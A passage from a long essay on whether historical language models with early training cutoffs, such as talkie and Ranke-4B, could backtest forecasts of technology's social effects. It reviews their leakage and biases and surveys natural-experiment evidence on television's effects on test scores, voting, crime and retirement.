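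The rule keeps modern words out of the answers, but a modern model still helped choose which pairs to keep. Talkie's training gave its modern judge more influence, sometimes with visible effects. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in listicles after this stage. Levine and colleagues concede that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and hope to use vintage models as judges in future.

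Lists do little harm to a backtest, but a judge that has read about television's effects would do more if it favoured answers that fit them. The judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, so any such influence is probably small, but nobody seems to have measured it. A cautious researcher could use the base model instead and present the questionnaire as a document to complete, such as an interview transcript that stops just before the answer.

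### What the models can do

Talkie's general ability is close to that of a good model from 2019. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, guessing scores 25%. Luo and colleagues report 49.8% for talkie and 48.8% for GPT-2 XL, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is about an eighth of talkie's size. They also report 36.1% for TypewriterLM and 65.9% for Qwen3-4B, a small modern model.

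Part of the gap comes from the test's modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote scenes about activities such as cooking and fishing in 19th-century prose, Qwen's score fell from 66.2% to 54.0% and TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Levine and colleagues found something similar when they trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. The twin did better on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead. The two models were close on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

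Talkie's performance on Underwood and colleagues' Chronologic test, which uses questions drawn from old books, depends heavily on how researchers obtain its answers. One method measures the probability a model assigns to each of several candidate answers. Talkie's base version beat every other model scored this way, in every category. In the other method, the model writes its own answer. Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 on the writing tasks with this method, against 66.6 for Kimi K3, a current Chinese model, and 22.6 against 94.4 on knowledge. Talkie would probably be more useful in a backtest that compared the probabilities of two possible effects than in one that asked for an essay on television.

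Talkie can reason a little about things it has never read about. When shown a few examples of Python, a programming language created some sixty years after Talkie's training cutoff, it sometimes writes a correct new program. In its best result, it was given code that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the code that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. Its other successes were all single lines or small edits to the examples. Predicting how television would change a town's evenings takes many more steps of reasoning.

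Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In September their page still listed it as forthcoming, and it seems not to have been released by early December. They also think they can gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Even a model at that level may be too weak for this purpose. In the forecasting study by Lippert and colleagues, GPT-4 did well but GPT-3.5 failed almost completely. This was a single experiment, and better prompts might have helped GPT-3.5, but it suggests that a time-locked model could fail the backtest because it is weak, even if simulation is a sound method.

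### How much later text gets in

Luo and colleagues measured knowledge and leakage with the same set of questions. They took events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025, removed descriptions that gave away the year, and kept the 1,744 events that a modern model could answer questions about correctly. They asked each historical model whether it knew of each event, what it was and when it happened. Under the strict criterion, an answer counts only if it gives the right year and adds something correct that was not in the question. The relaxed criterion doesn't require the right year. Correct answers about events before the cutoff show what the model has learned, and correct answers about later events suggest leakage.

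| Model and cutoff | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base (1930) | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| talkie, chat (1930) | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base (1913) | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, chat, larger training set (1913) | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900, a smaller model (1900) | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

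Talkie's 0.9%, or about nine events out of 1,025, almost certainly understates how much later text got into its training data, though it is very low compared with the modern models' rates in the previous section. The chat version of talkie correctly described six times as many pre-1931 events as the base version, and it cannot have learned all that history from etiquette manuals. Most of the knowledge must already have been in the base model, but the questions failed to bring it out. They can miss leaked facts in the same way, and more easily, because a stray document mentions an event once, while the old newspapers covered theirs for weeks. Leakage also tripled between the two versions. The chat training may have brought out facts that were already there, or the modern models used in it may have added some.

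The best-known leak concerns Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie named Roosevelt and listed several New Deal laws. The project's page is inconsistent about which version gave this answer. A caption attributes it to the 13-billion model, while the text cites it as evidence of leakage in the earlier 7-billion version. The larger model has the Roosevelt leak either way, because Levine and colleagues write that it "additionally" has some knowledge of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The division of Germany matters most for a television backtest, since it means that some of talkie's text dates from the late 1940s or after, when Americans were buying their first television sets.

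Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to probable sources. When asked when the Republic of Czecho-Slovakia was founded, the model answered 1918, five years after its 1913 cutoff. The answer probably came from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. Library catalogues often date a whole series by its first volume, so later volumes had passed the filter. An early version of the model also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a year when most American homes had a television. That description apparently came from a volume of the House of Representatives' journal, which began in 1789.

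This kind of error is easy to fix once found. Leaked attitudes are harder to catch. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests could miss social values from after 1913, because detecting them requires getting particular answers from the model and judging each one. A few stray volumes are unlikely to change a model's general outlook much. A researcher running a backtest could reduce the remaining risk by searching the training text for later writing about the technology being tested. TypewriterLM's developers have released their training text, which makes such a search possible, but talkie's developers have not.

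### Surprisal and foresight

The main published evidence on whether these models can anticipate the future uses surprisal, a measure of how improbable a model finds a piece of text. If the model gives a text the probability p, then

bits per byte = −log₂ p ÷ (length of the text in bytes),

where a byte is roughly one character. Dividing by length makes long and short texts comparable, and each additional bit halves the probability.

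Levine and colleagues computed Talkie's surprisal for nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". It rose after 1930, climbed most steeply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern with their Wikipedia events. Talkie's base version averaged 1.14 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.61 after it. For a 100-character description, the difference is about 47 bits, which makes a later event's description typically about a hundred trillion times less probable than an earlier one's. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 to 1.60, while the surprisal of a modern model, Llama 3.1, stayed nearly flat across the decades.

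The curve that Levine and colleagues present as an early look at how well talkie anticipates the future is better read as a measure of unfamiliarity. Much of the surprise comes from individual words. Kocur placed words from before and after 1918 in matching sentences, and the later words had a surprisal about 3.1 bits per byte higher in the largest Polish model. Talkie would assign a low probability to a report that shops have begun selling transistor radios because of the word "transistor", even if smaller radios were predictable from its training text. Style has a similar effect. In the Chronologic test, some modern models did worse than chance at picking out the genuine period answer by its probability, because they assign low probability to old-fashioned prose.

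Surprisal also depends on which sources a model was trained on, as Liu showed with Chinese court annals that narrate events year by year. Relative to a modern model, Lüshi-1840's surprisal was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. The rise began well before 1840, however, because the court chronicles that made up most of its later training text end in 1820. Adding later court records to a smaller model's training text cut its ratio from 1.33 to 1.16. Another model, trained on a collection that included the test annals, still had a ratio of 1.09. The later books and notes that Liu knew to be in the training text had no visible effect on the results. A rising curve therefore shows that most of a model's training text ends at about the right time, but it does not rule out some later text.

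The larger problem is that these lists contain only events that happened, so they can't test whether a model can tell what will happen from what won't. A fairer test would give the model pairs of sentences in equally familiar words, such as "families who own a television visit their neighbours less often" and the same sentence with "more often". If the model assigned a higher probability to the first, that would be a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Neither team reports a test of this kind, so no one yet knows whether talkie or TypewriterLM has any skill at predicting how a technology affects people.

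### The viewpoint of the printed record

A 1930 cutoff does not give a model the outlook of someone living in 1930. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tried talkie before its release, reports asking 100 copies of it what year it was. The median answer was about 1860, and one answer named James Buchanan as president and Abraham Lincoln as his expected successor. The cause is partly the mixture of training text, which covers far more than the 1920s, and partly the chat training, which used etiquette books, including one from 1859. Breen thinks the chat version sounds more like a late Victorian parlour than the base model does.

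A model that responds as if it were 1860 is of little use for forecasting television, because its responses reflect no knowledge of radio or cinema. The wording of a prompt can shift the period. When Breen asked for a poem in more modern language, the result moved towards the 1920s. A backtest should therefore state the year, provide context such as a few newspaper items from the relevant month, and check that the model's answers stay in that year.

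Breen also asked 70 copies of talkie about their age, occupation and home. The people described in the answers were overwhelmingly male, lived in London surprisingly often, and tended to be physicians, journalists, gentlemen or compositors. Such people wrote and printed books, but they poorly represent the households that later bought televisions.

This is also a central complaint in the sharpest criticism of talkie so far, *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), by Polay and Jack, doctoral students in history, and Farr, a doctoral student in computer science. They argue that the training text probably reflects white, male and elite writers above all, and that the model's answers are then presented with great confidence as the view of the whole period. Handwritten sources are missing, as is nearly everything in other languages. The article reproduces an answer from talkie that it would not let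 a black professor teach its child. They point out that a casual user cannot know whose opinion this was. They want the team to release the training text and to design future models with archivists and historians. Five months before the release, Farr met two of the developers and asked how they would choose texts and acknowledge gaps. Farr says they showed only vague interest.

The developers had already addressed some of these points. In their announcement, they warned that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can be offensive, and they called adding other languages a high priority. According to Polay and colleagues, David Duvenaud said on the *Hard Fork* podcast that the team wanted everything to be public and that 1930 was the latest cutoff with almost no legal trouble. The team also described the usual safety training as putting a thumb on the scale. After the release, it added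 a filter that hides offensive answers behind a warning, which the critics consider inadequate.

For a backtest, the developers seem right about the safety training. If prejudice affected whom people visited or which programmes they watched, a model trained to be more polite than people were at the time would predict the wrong behaviour. The critics are right about the sources, though the problem is worse for a simulator than for a forecaster. A forecaster needs information about how people lived, and educated observers wrote about that at length. A simulator has to play a factory worker's wife in Ohio, and if talkie was trained mostly on what physicians and journalists wrote about such women, it will play their idea of her. The critics also complain that nobody has shown talkie can predict anything, and the surprisal curves do not show that it can.

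### Which models fit which technology

Models with several different cutoffs are available for television. Talkie is the easiest to use because its base version, chat version and modern twin can all be downloaded from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its nominal cutoff falls well before most homes had a television, but the model lacks the Depression, the war and most of the great age of radio, which a forecaster in 1946 would have known about. TypewriterLM's training text ends before regular radio broadcasting began, so a researcher would have to explain broadcasting to it before explaining television.

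Ranke-4B, a family of models from economic historians in Zurich and Cologne, has better cutoff dates: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. The models have 4 billion parameters each and were trained on 80 billion tokens. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a modern model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed. They want models that reproduce what people of a period believed and what they were still unsure about. When a reader asked on a web forum in December 2025 how they keep later text out, the developer replied that they drop documents with doubtful dates and, where several dates are possible, assume the latest (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025). This rule should exclude some of the misdated material that got into TypewriterLM, if the catalogue gives any sign that the date is doubtful.

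Because Ranke-4B is a family of models, a researcher could ask the 1929, 1939 and 1946 versions the same questions about television and see whether the forecasts improve as the technology gets closer. The models may be hard to obtain. In May 2026 the history-llms page on Hugging Face listed no public collections, and Luo and colleagues tested four other historical models but not Ranke-4B.

Video games are the hardest of the three technologies to test. They began to reach homes in the early 1970s, so the test needs a model with a cutoff of about 1970, and there seems to be no text-generating model with a cutoff between 1946 and 1999. The closest is StoriesLM, which Suproteem Sarkar trained on American newspapers, with cutoffs from 1900 to 1963. But it has only 110 million parameters, and it is an encoder, a type of model that analyses text and can fill in a missing word but does not write.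 A researcher could compare the probabilities it gives to "less" and "more" in a sentence about children's play, but could not use it to simulate a child.

Copyright explains much of the gap. In the United States, most works published in 1970 will stay protected for 95 years, until the end of 2065. Works from before 1964 lost protection earlier if nobody renewed it, which is presumably why free newspaper archives, and StoriesLM with them, stop in 1963. Government documents are free to use from any year, but congressional reports would give a model little information about children's play. Ranke-4B's 1946 cutoff shows that researchers can go beyond the public domain, and commercial developers routinely train on protected text. Someone with access to a large newspaper archive could probably train a model with a 1970 cutoff, though sharing it might raise legal problems. Lüshi-1840 and the Polish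 models, released in autumn 2026, extend the method to new languages, but their cutoffs are even earlier.

There are more models to choose from for social media, because finance researchers need models that cannot have read about later stock prices. ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by then. *DatedGPT* and the "point-in-time" models of Kelly and colleagues (2026) also use yearly cutoffs. Facebook opened in 2004, so the useful versions run from 1999 to about 2003, and ChronoGPT clearly covers them. Most of this text was digital from the start, which avoids the scanning errors. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a family of such models that can hold a conversation and whose weights are freely available. It presents their accuracy as a conservative lower bound on what was predictable at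 the time. A stronger model with the same cutoff might have predicted more. The yearly models are also small, and Luo and colleagues put the largest at 4 billion parameters, under a third of talkie's size.

| Technology | Cutoff wanted | Models that exist | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 1930s to 1946 | talkie (1930); Ranke-4B (1933, 1939, 1946) | talkie has read some text from after the war; Ranke-4B had no public collections in May 2026 |
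| Video games | About 1970 | None that writes text; StoriesLM (to 1963) can fill in missing words | Copyright on text published after 1963 |
| Social media | 1999 to about 2003 | ChronoGPT, including conversational versions; possibly other yearly families | Small models, with at most 4 billion parameters |

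## Television

The evidence for testing simulations of television's long-term effects comes mainly from natural experiments. The best known uses television's uneven arrival in the United States, where a problem with radio interference in 1948 made some towns wait years longer than others.

### The licensing freeze

American shops began selling television sets in 1938, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allowed full commercial broadcasting from July 1941. Within a year the government banned new stations to save materials for the war. After the war the FCC issued over 100 licences in two years, then realised that it had put stations so close together that their signals interfered. It stopped issuing licences in September 1948 and resumed in April 1952.

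People bought television sets quickly where there was a signal. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, reports that ownership in many markets rose from zero to 70% of households in about five years. In 1950, fewer than 1% of homes had a set in markets that did not yet have a station. By 1960, 87% of American households had a set, and they watched an average of five and a half hours a day.

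Broadcasters and the FCC both favoured large markets, and broadcasters also wanted rich ones, so the order in which markets got television was not random. Gentzkow found that population and total income explain 69% of the variation in when a market got television. The remaining variation shows no clear relation to schooling, age, race or earlier voter turnout, so it looks random. Signals travelled about 100 miles, which brought television to places that would never have attracted a station. Newton County, Indiana, had no sizeable towns and only 27 people per square mile, but it was within range of Chicago. A researcher can compare it with equally rural counties that had no big city nearby.

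The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in places without television from the change in places that have just received it. This removes national trends and permanent differences between places. It also removes any effect of television that reached the whole country at once, such as any change network programmes made to national politics or manners even in towns with no signal. Because nearly everyone had television by the late 1950s, these studies mostly measure the effect of getting it a few years sooner.

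### Test scores

In *Preschool Television Viewing and Adolescent Test Scores*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2008) applied the method to children. They used scores from the Coleman study, a survey that tested American pupils in the autumn of 1965. Their sample included more than 300,000 pupils aged about 11, 14 and 17, who were born while television was spreading.

In an earlier version, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Television Rot Your Brain?*, explain the logic with two cities. One gets television in 1948 and the other in 1951. In the first city, all three age groups grew up with it. In the second, the oldest pupils had none until they were three. If early television harms children, the oldest pupils in the second city should do unusually well compared with the younger ones there, and the first city should show no such pattern. In symbols, the score of pupil i is

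yᵢ = ψ·yearsᵢ + Xᵢβ + δ_g + W_cγ_g + μ_s + εᵢ,

where yearsᵢ is the number of preschool years with a television at home, X is the pupil's background, δ_g and μ_s allow for differences between grades and schools, W_c is the size and income of the local market (whose influence may differ by grade), and ε is everything else. The number of interest is ψ, the effect of one more year. To estimate it, they used only the differences in exposure that came from when television reached each area.

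The Coleman study has no data on when families bought a television, so Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated each child's expected years of exposure from local ownership. For example, if the share of households with a set in a child's county rose by one percentage point a year, from 10% when the child was two to 14% when the child was six, the child's expected exposure was 0.10 + 0.11 + 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.6 years.

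Each additional preschool year with television raised average scores by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The data rule out a decrease larger than about 0.03 standard deviations per year. If the effect adds up evenly, five such years would move a typical child from the 50th percentile to the 54th on the central estimate, or to about the 44th in the worst case the data allow.

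The estimated effect was about +0.06 for reading and +0.07 for general knowledge, both on the edge of statistical significance, and slightly negative but uncertain for mathematics. The gains were largest for children whose families did not mainly speak English at home, those whose mothers had not finished high school, and non-white children. Gentzkow and Shapiro think the effect depends on what a child would otherwise have been doing, which seems right. Television may teach a child new words in a home with few books and few English speakers, but a child who would otherwise have been read to may learn fewer words by watching it.

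Their data also show why simply comparing heavy and light viewers is a poor way to build an answer key. Pupils who watched more had higher scores when they adjusted for family background but not wealth, and lower scores when they adjusted for wealth but not background. Earlier researchers could have found that television helped or harmed test scores depending on which questions their survey included.

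Nearly every pupil lived within range of a station by the age of six, so the study can measure only the effects of television in the preschool years, not the effects of watching at ten or fifteen.

### What children gave up

A small survey from 1959 gives a better idea of how children's days changed. Schramm, Lyle and Parker compared two similar towns in western Canada, only one of which had television. First-graders in the town with television watched for 100 minutes a day. According to Gentzkow and Shapiro's summary, they spent 35 fewer minutes on radio than first-graders in the other town, 33 fewer at play, 20 fewer on reading and films, and 13 fewer asleep. These reductions total 101 minutes, almost exactly the time spent watching. Sixth-graders in the town with television did 15 minutes less homework.

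Two towns can differ for many reasons, so the exact differences in minutes are not very reliable. But a Boston survey from 1950–51 also found that children in homes with a television spent less time on radio, reading, homework and active play, and went to bed almost half an hour later. Children apparently gave up some homework and reading for television with no visible harm to their later scores. A forecaster could have correctly predicted the drop in homework and still been wrong about its effect on scores.

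### Earlier retirement

In *Labor Supply and Entertainment Innovations*, Fenton and Koenig (2025) used Social Security work histories to test whether better home entertainment made people work less. They estimate that the launch of a television station lowered the probability of working by about 0.3 percentage points, mainly because older people retired.

The American Economic Association's *Entertainment technology and work behavior* (2025) breaks the result down by age. Among people over 50, employment fell by about 0.3 points after a launch and kept falling in later years. Among younger people the estimate was about a third as large and indistinguishable from zero. The retirement rate rose by 0.25 points, which brought retirement forward by roughly two months on average. (The 0.3 figure probably describes the older group best, since an average that included many younger workers would be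 lower.)

Economists had already tried to calculate this effect with theoretical models of how people divide their time between work and leisure. Fenton and Koenig measured a smaller effect on work than those models implied. Language models, another kind of simulator, also overestimated effects in the short experiments described earlier.

### Voting

Gentzkow's study of turnout covers about 3,000 counties and the elections from 1940 to 1972. In elections without a presidential race, turnout fell by 0.196 percentage points for each year since television had arrived. The standard error was 0.048, so a plausible range, two standard errors either way, is about 0.1 to 0.3 points a year. In presidential years the estimated fall was 0.067 points a year, and the true effect could easily be zero.

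In Gentzkow's preferred calculation, television's annual effects add up to a 5.6-point reduction in turnout for non-presidential elections outside the South by 1970, about half of the decline since the 1950s. Other reasonable versions of the calculation give reductions of 4.1 to 9.5 points, and Gentzkow advises "a great deal of caution" about the totals. The evidence that television lowered turnout is much firmer than the evidence for the size of the effect. The estimated effect was negative in all 18 separate comparisons among similar counties and statistically significant in 17.

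The likely explanation is that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which carried more politics. Until 1963 the evening news on NBC and CBS lasted fifteen minutes, and the text of a 1950s national newscast would have filled only three columns of a newspaper's front page. Local races got hardly any coverage. In a 1952 national survey, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress.

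Evidence from Canada makes Gentzkow's explanation more convincing. In the 1950s, the Canadian government allowed only one station, public or private, in each new market. 190researchblog, in *National Content, Local Consequences*, summarises a 2026 study of the effects by Bühler and Dickens. Turnout fell by 2.1 percentage points where the station was public and concentrated on national programmes, but did not change detectably where it was private and also carried local news. Members of Parliament from districts with public television also spoke less about local matters and voted with their party more often. These results mean that television's effect on voting depends on which kind of station gets the licence.

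### Crime

The freeze also allowed a test of whether television causes crime. *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States* (Hennigan, Heath and colleagues, 1982) compared places that got television before the freeze with places that had to wait. If television causes crime, crime should rise in the early places around 1951 and in the late ones around 1955. A coincidental rise, such as a local crime wave, is unlikely to occur in both groups at those times.

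Larceny, which is theft without force or a break-in, rose both times, in cities and in whole states. Violent crime, burglary and car theft showed no consistent change. Since crime shows of the time portrayed violence far more often than larceny, viewers were probably not copying what they saw. Hennigan and colleagues tentatively blame the advertisements and comfortable homes shown on television, which may have made poorer viewers feel deprived. This is a reasonable guess about motive. In a 1984 reprint, they also warn against reading too much into the result for violence.

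A chapter from the popular Freakonomics series reports that cities that got television early and those that got it late had similar rates of violent crime beforehand, but that by 1970 the rate was twice as high in the early cities. This may not conflict with the result from Hennigan and colleagues, because children who grew up with television would reach the most crime-prone ages years after the point where that study looked for a jump. But the early cities were also the largest, and other changes in large American cities in the 1960s could also explain the difference. A fair answer key would record a rise in larceny and leave violent crime unresolved.

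### The three Canadian towns

Fears that television draws people away from clubs and public meetings rest heavily on a single study. In 1973 the psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams learned of a Canadian town, called Notel in the research, that had no television because it lay in a valley but was about to get one channel. *The Town Without Television*, McMillen's comic about the project, describes how the researchers arrived just before broadcasts began so that they could measure the town before and after. They compared it with Unitel, which already had one channel, and Multitel, which had several. An early account by Williams appears in *Telecommunications in Transcultural Perspective*, a collection of conference papers edited by Steinbring and Granzberg (1980).

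Two years later, Notel's children were more aggressive in the playground, and its residents took part in fewer community activities. There were weak signs of harm to reading in the second and third grades but none in the eighth. This is compatible with Gentzkow and Shapiro's findings, since the pupils they studied were all at least eleven when tested, and a small early setback could have faded by then.

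Measuring the town beforehand was a strength of the study, but only one town received television. If Notel had lost a popular coach or church organiser in those two years, the decline could have looked the same. The economist Olken notes that Robert Putnam, who in *Bowling Alone* blamed television for much of the decline in American community life, relied on this one study to show cause and effect. Olken's own work in Indonesia compares many more places. Villages that could receive one more channel had about 7% fewer social groups, and adults took part in less village life. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that television reduces club life, but they are weaker evidence of how large the fall was in American towns.

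### A first set and an extra channel

Like the Indonesian result, the most recent large study of television and wellbeing concerns additional channels. West Germany had only public television until 1984. When commercial channels began, few homes had cable, and the law did not allow private companies to build transmitters, so they could only use frequencies that happened to be free on existing public masts. In 1988 a powerful frequency became available at Wesel, near the Dutch border, and millions of people could watch the commercial channel RTLplus with an ordinary aerial, while others in the same state could not.

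Chadi and Hoffmann, in *Television, health, and happiness* (2026), followed people on both sides of this line in a long-running household survey. Those who gained the channel watched about 1.6 more hours of television a week. Their life satisfaction rose by 0.29 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard error of 0.08. Their satisfaction with their health and their visits to the doctor did not change significantly. The gain in life satisfaction weakened in 1991 but was still visible in 1992.

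In the same survey, people who watched more television were less satisfied with their lives and their health. Most of that pattern disappeared when Chadi and Hoffmann followed the same individuals over time. Unhappiness seems to lead people to watch more television, and a language model trained on the older research may well reverse cause and effect.

The additional 1.6 hours of weekly viewing probably didn't produce the whole gain. Chadi and Hoffmann's calculation implies a gain of 0.18 points per additional weekly hour, while losing a job typically lowers scores on the same scale by 0.5 to 1 point. People may have watched more than they reported, as Chadi and Hoffmann suspect. They may also have enjoyed their existing viewing hours more because they could now watch shows like *Knight Rider*. The 0.29-point gain from getting the channel is therefore a safer entry in the answer key than the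 hourly figure. But it comes largely from one transmitter's area, so some other local improvement could account for part of it.

None of this shows how a first television affects a household. The Germans already watched about 20 hours a week, and the new channel added 8%. An American family in 1950 went from no television to more than four hours a day, and gave up time for radio, play and reading. In Germany, the extra viewing time seems to have come from housework. *Television and the Labour Supply* (Nieto Castro, 2020) found something similar when digital broadcasting brought more channels to Britain. Mothers did less housework, perhaps because television kept the children busy, but fathers and people without children did not. If a backtest question about "television" doesn't specify whether it means a first set or more channels, a correct answer could be marked wrong.

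### What was on

*Sesame Street*, an educational programme for small children, began in November 1969 with a racially mixed cast and women who had jobs. Some places received the stations that carried it much better than others. In *Casting roles, casting votes*, Duquennois and Zeng (2024) compared people who were under school age in 1969 with people who were slightly too old for the programme, in places with good and poor reception. They used 57,221 responses to election surveys from 2006 to 2020, when the children had reached middle age.

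A 20-point rise in the share of households that could receive the programme increased turnout among those children by 4.4%. They were also 13% more likely to report voting for minority candidates for the House of Representatives and 9.7% more likely to report voting for women. White respondents showed less bias against black people.

The size of the turnout effect is hard to believe for a children's program watched forty years earlier. Roughly half of the small children who could receive *Sesame Street* watched it in a given week, so a 20-point rise in coverage means about 10 more viewers per 100 children. If turnout is around 70%, a 4.4% increase means about three more voters per 100, or nearly one for every three new viewers. But turnout in the surveys could be checked against official records, and higher turnout is consistent with the greater political knowledge that Duquennois and Zeng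 also found.

If the direction of the effect is right, television lowered turnout when it replaced newspapers with light entertainment and raised it when *Sesame Street* gave small children an hour of lessons. Other studies that Duquennois and Zeng cite are consistent with this. In Italy, exposure to light entertainment channels in the 1980s increased votes for populists, especially among people who had watched as children. Nobody in 1945 could have known about *Sesame Street*, so a forecast from that date has to include a guess about what broadcasters would show.

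| Outcome | Change in exposure | Measured effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers' test scores | One more preschool year with television | +0.02 standard deviations; harm above about 0.03 ruled out | High |
| Employment over 50 | Launch of a station | About −0.3 percentage points | High |
| Turnout in non-presidential elections | Each year after television arrived | −0.2 percentage points | High for direction, low for the long-run total |
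| Larceny | Arrival of television | Rise | Moderate |
| Violent crime | Arrival of television | No consistent change at first; later effect disputed | Low |
| Community life | First channel in one town; extra channels in Indonesia | Fall; about 7% fewer groups per extra channel | Moderate for direction |
| Life satisfaction | Commercial channel added to public ones | +0.29 on a scale from 0 to 10 | Moderate |
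| Adult turnout of *Sesame Street*'s first audience | 20 points more coverage | +4.4% | Low for size |

### What people expected

Some of the best-placed observers were wrong about the direction of television's effect on politics. Gentzkow quotes a 1951 description of television as "a better medium for truth". In 1960 Sig Mickelson, the head of CBS News, foresaw an "infinite broadening of the democratic process", and two years later Frank Stanton, the president of CBS, wrote of a "new direct and sensitive link" between Washington and the people. Both men had reason to be hopeful because they worked for a television network. By then most Americans had a television, and turnout was already falling faster where television had arrived first.

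Forecasts from before the Second World War are a cleaner comparison. Several researchers in the 1930s tried to predict the effects of new inventions systematically. In 1933 the sociologist William Ogburn, with S. C. Gilfillan, published a list of 150 social effects of radio. One was that people would become more alike because they heard the same things. In 1935 the psychologists Hadley Cantril and Gordon Allport argued in *The Psychology of Radio* that broadcasting encourages people to think and feel alike. Ogburn also directed a 1937 US government report on technological trends, to which Gilfillan contributed. It named television among thirteen inventions likely to matter.

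The forecasters were right that television would be important. The Canadian study also gives some support to the idea that broadcasting makes people more alike, since it found that national programmes made politics less local. But a list of 150 effects that doesn't estimate their sizes is bound to include some correct predictions, and "more alike" is too vague to score as it stands. A time-locked model could easily produce a similar list.

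Television reduced voter turnout, so radio, the obvious precedent, would have misled forecasters. Gentzkow cites research by Strömberg showing that the spread of radio in the 1930s increased turnout in elections for governor. Someone who knew this in 1940 would reasonably have expected television, which adds pictures, to raise turnout at least as much. But people can read a newspaper while the radio is on, and early television carried much less news. To predict the decline, a forecaster would have needed to consider how people would fit television into their evenings.

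Fears about television proved no more accurate than hopes for it. Education Week (1988) reported on a review of research on television and children, published about forty years after television began to spread. The review questioned several common beliefs, including that television shortens attention spans, makes children passive and lowers reading achievement. It said that any major effect on schooling had "yet to be determined". Later, better evidence still puts the average effect on test scores close to zero.

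Television also had effects that few people had been looking for. People retired two months sooner and committed more petty theft. *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2023) found another effect among entertainers. When a local television station opened, the pay of the biggest stars rose sharply and lesser performers lost out, because audiences who could watch the stars had less need for other performers.

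Even people who know a community well can miss such effects. A paper in Steinbring and Granzberg's collection describes the Ramah Navajo, who opened their own radio station in New Mexico in 1972. The leaders hoped it would build pride in education and a sense of community, and it did help with schooling. But Navajo custom restricts certain songs and coyote stories to particular seasons. Once the station had them on tape, young engineers played them at the wrong time of year, which offended older listeners.

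### What a simulator would have to get right

Most of the firmly measured effects of television are small, so a researcher needs a great many simulated people to detect them. Suppose 70% of simulated people over 50 are working, and television lowers that by 0.3 percentage points. If the branches with and without television contain different people, a researcher would need about 370,000 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Running the same people through both branches could reduce this to a few thousand, but only if television is the only thing that changes their answers. Language models are not that consistent, since even the layout of a prompt can change their answers.

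A simulator that exaggerates television's effects might wrongly predict that children in the 1950s would become listless and unable to read, much as television's critics did. A simulator that always predicted hardly any change would seem accurate on test scores but miss the fall in voter turnout.

The fall in voter turnout is the most interesting item on the list for testing whether simulating people's lives can work better than asking a model for its opinion. It seems to have happened in ordinary steps. A family bought a television and spent its evenings watching it, stopped reading the newspaper, couldn't name the candidates for Congress, and didn't vote. Each step is easy to believe, but an observer who looked only at the first, with politicians now visible in people's living rooms, would have expected turnout to rise. A good simulator might predict the fall by following the family through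 the week, if it were told that the evening news would last only fifteen minutes.

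## Video games

Television reached a town on the date a station began broadcasting to it, but video games have no comparable arrival date. *Pong* appeared in American bars and arcades in 1972, and the first home console, the Magnavox Odyssey, went on sale the same year. Atari's 2600 console, released in 1977, brought games into millions of homes. The American market collapsed in 1983, and Nintendo revived it a few years later. Some people played online on home computers in the 1990s, and online play spread to consoles in the early 2000s.

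At every stage, families could buy video games wherever there was a shop, so no boundary like the edge of a television signal separated people who could play from people who couldn't. Sales figures don't help much either. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2011), in *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime*, complain that the industry reports only national totals. Arcades were local, and some American towns restricted them, but residents of those towns were presumably already worried about their teenagers.

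The games also changed far more than television sets did. *Pong* was two paddles and a dot, while most of the useful measurements concern games sold since about 2000. A forecaster in 1970 would have had to imagine those games before predicting their effects, so the lack of a capable model with a cutoff near 1970 matters a little less. Researchers could test models with cutoffs from 1999 onwards on the later measurements, although those models would have been trained on two decades of argument about games.

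### The dispute over aggression

Most of the debate about video games has been over whether violent games make young people aggressive. Researchers usually report a correlation, r, or the closely related standardised coefficient. A coefficient of 0.1 means that a teenager whose violent play is one standard deviation above average tends to be 0.1 standard deviations more aggressive, after adjusting for whatever else the study measured.

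In 2010 the psychologist Craig Anderson and colleagues published *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) of laboratory experiments, one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. They found correlations of around 0.2 and concluded that violent games are "a causal risk factor" for aggressive behaviour. In 2015 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 101 studies of children and adolescents in *Do Angry Birds Make for Angry Children?* and found a correlation of 0.06.

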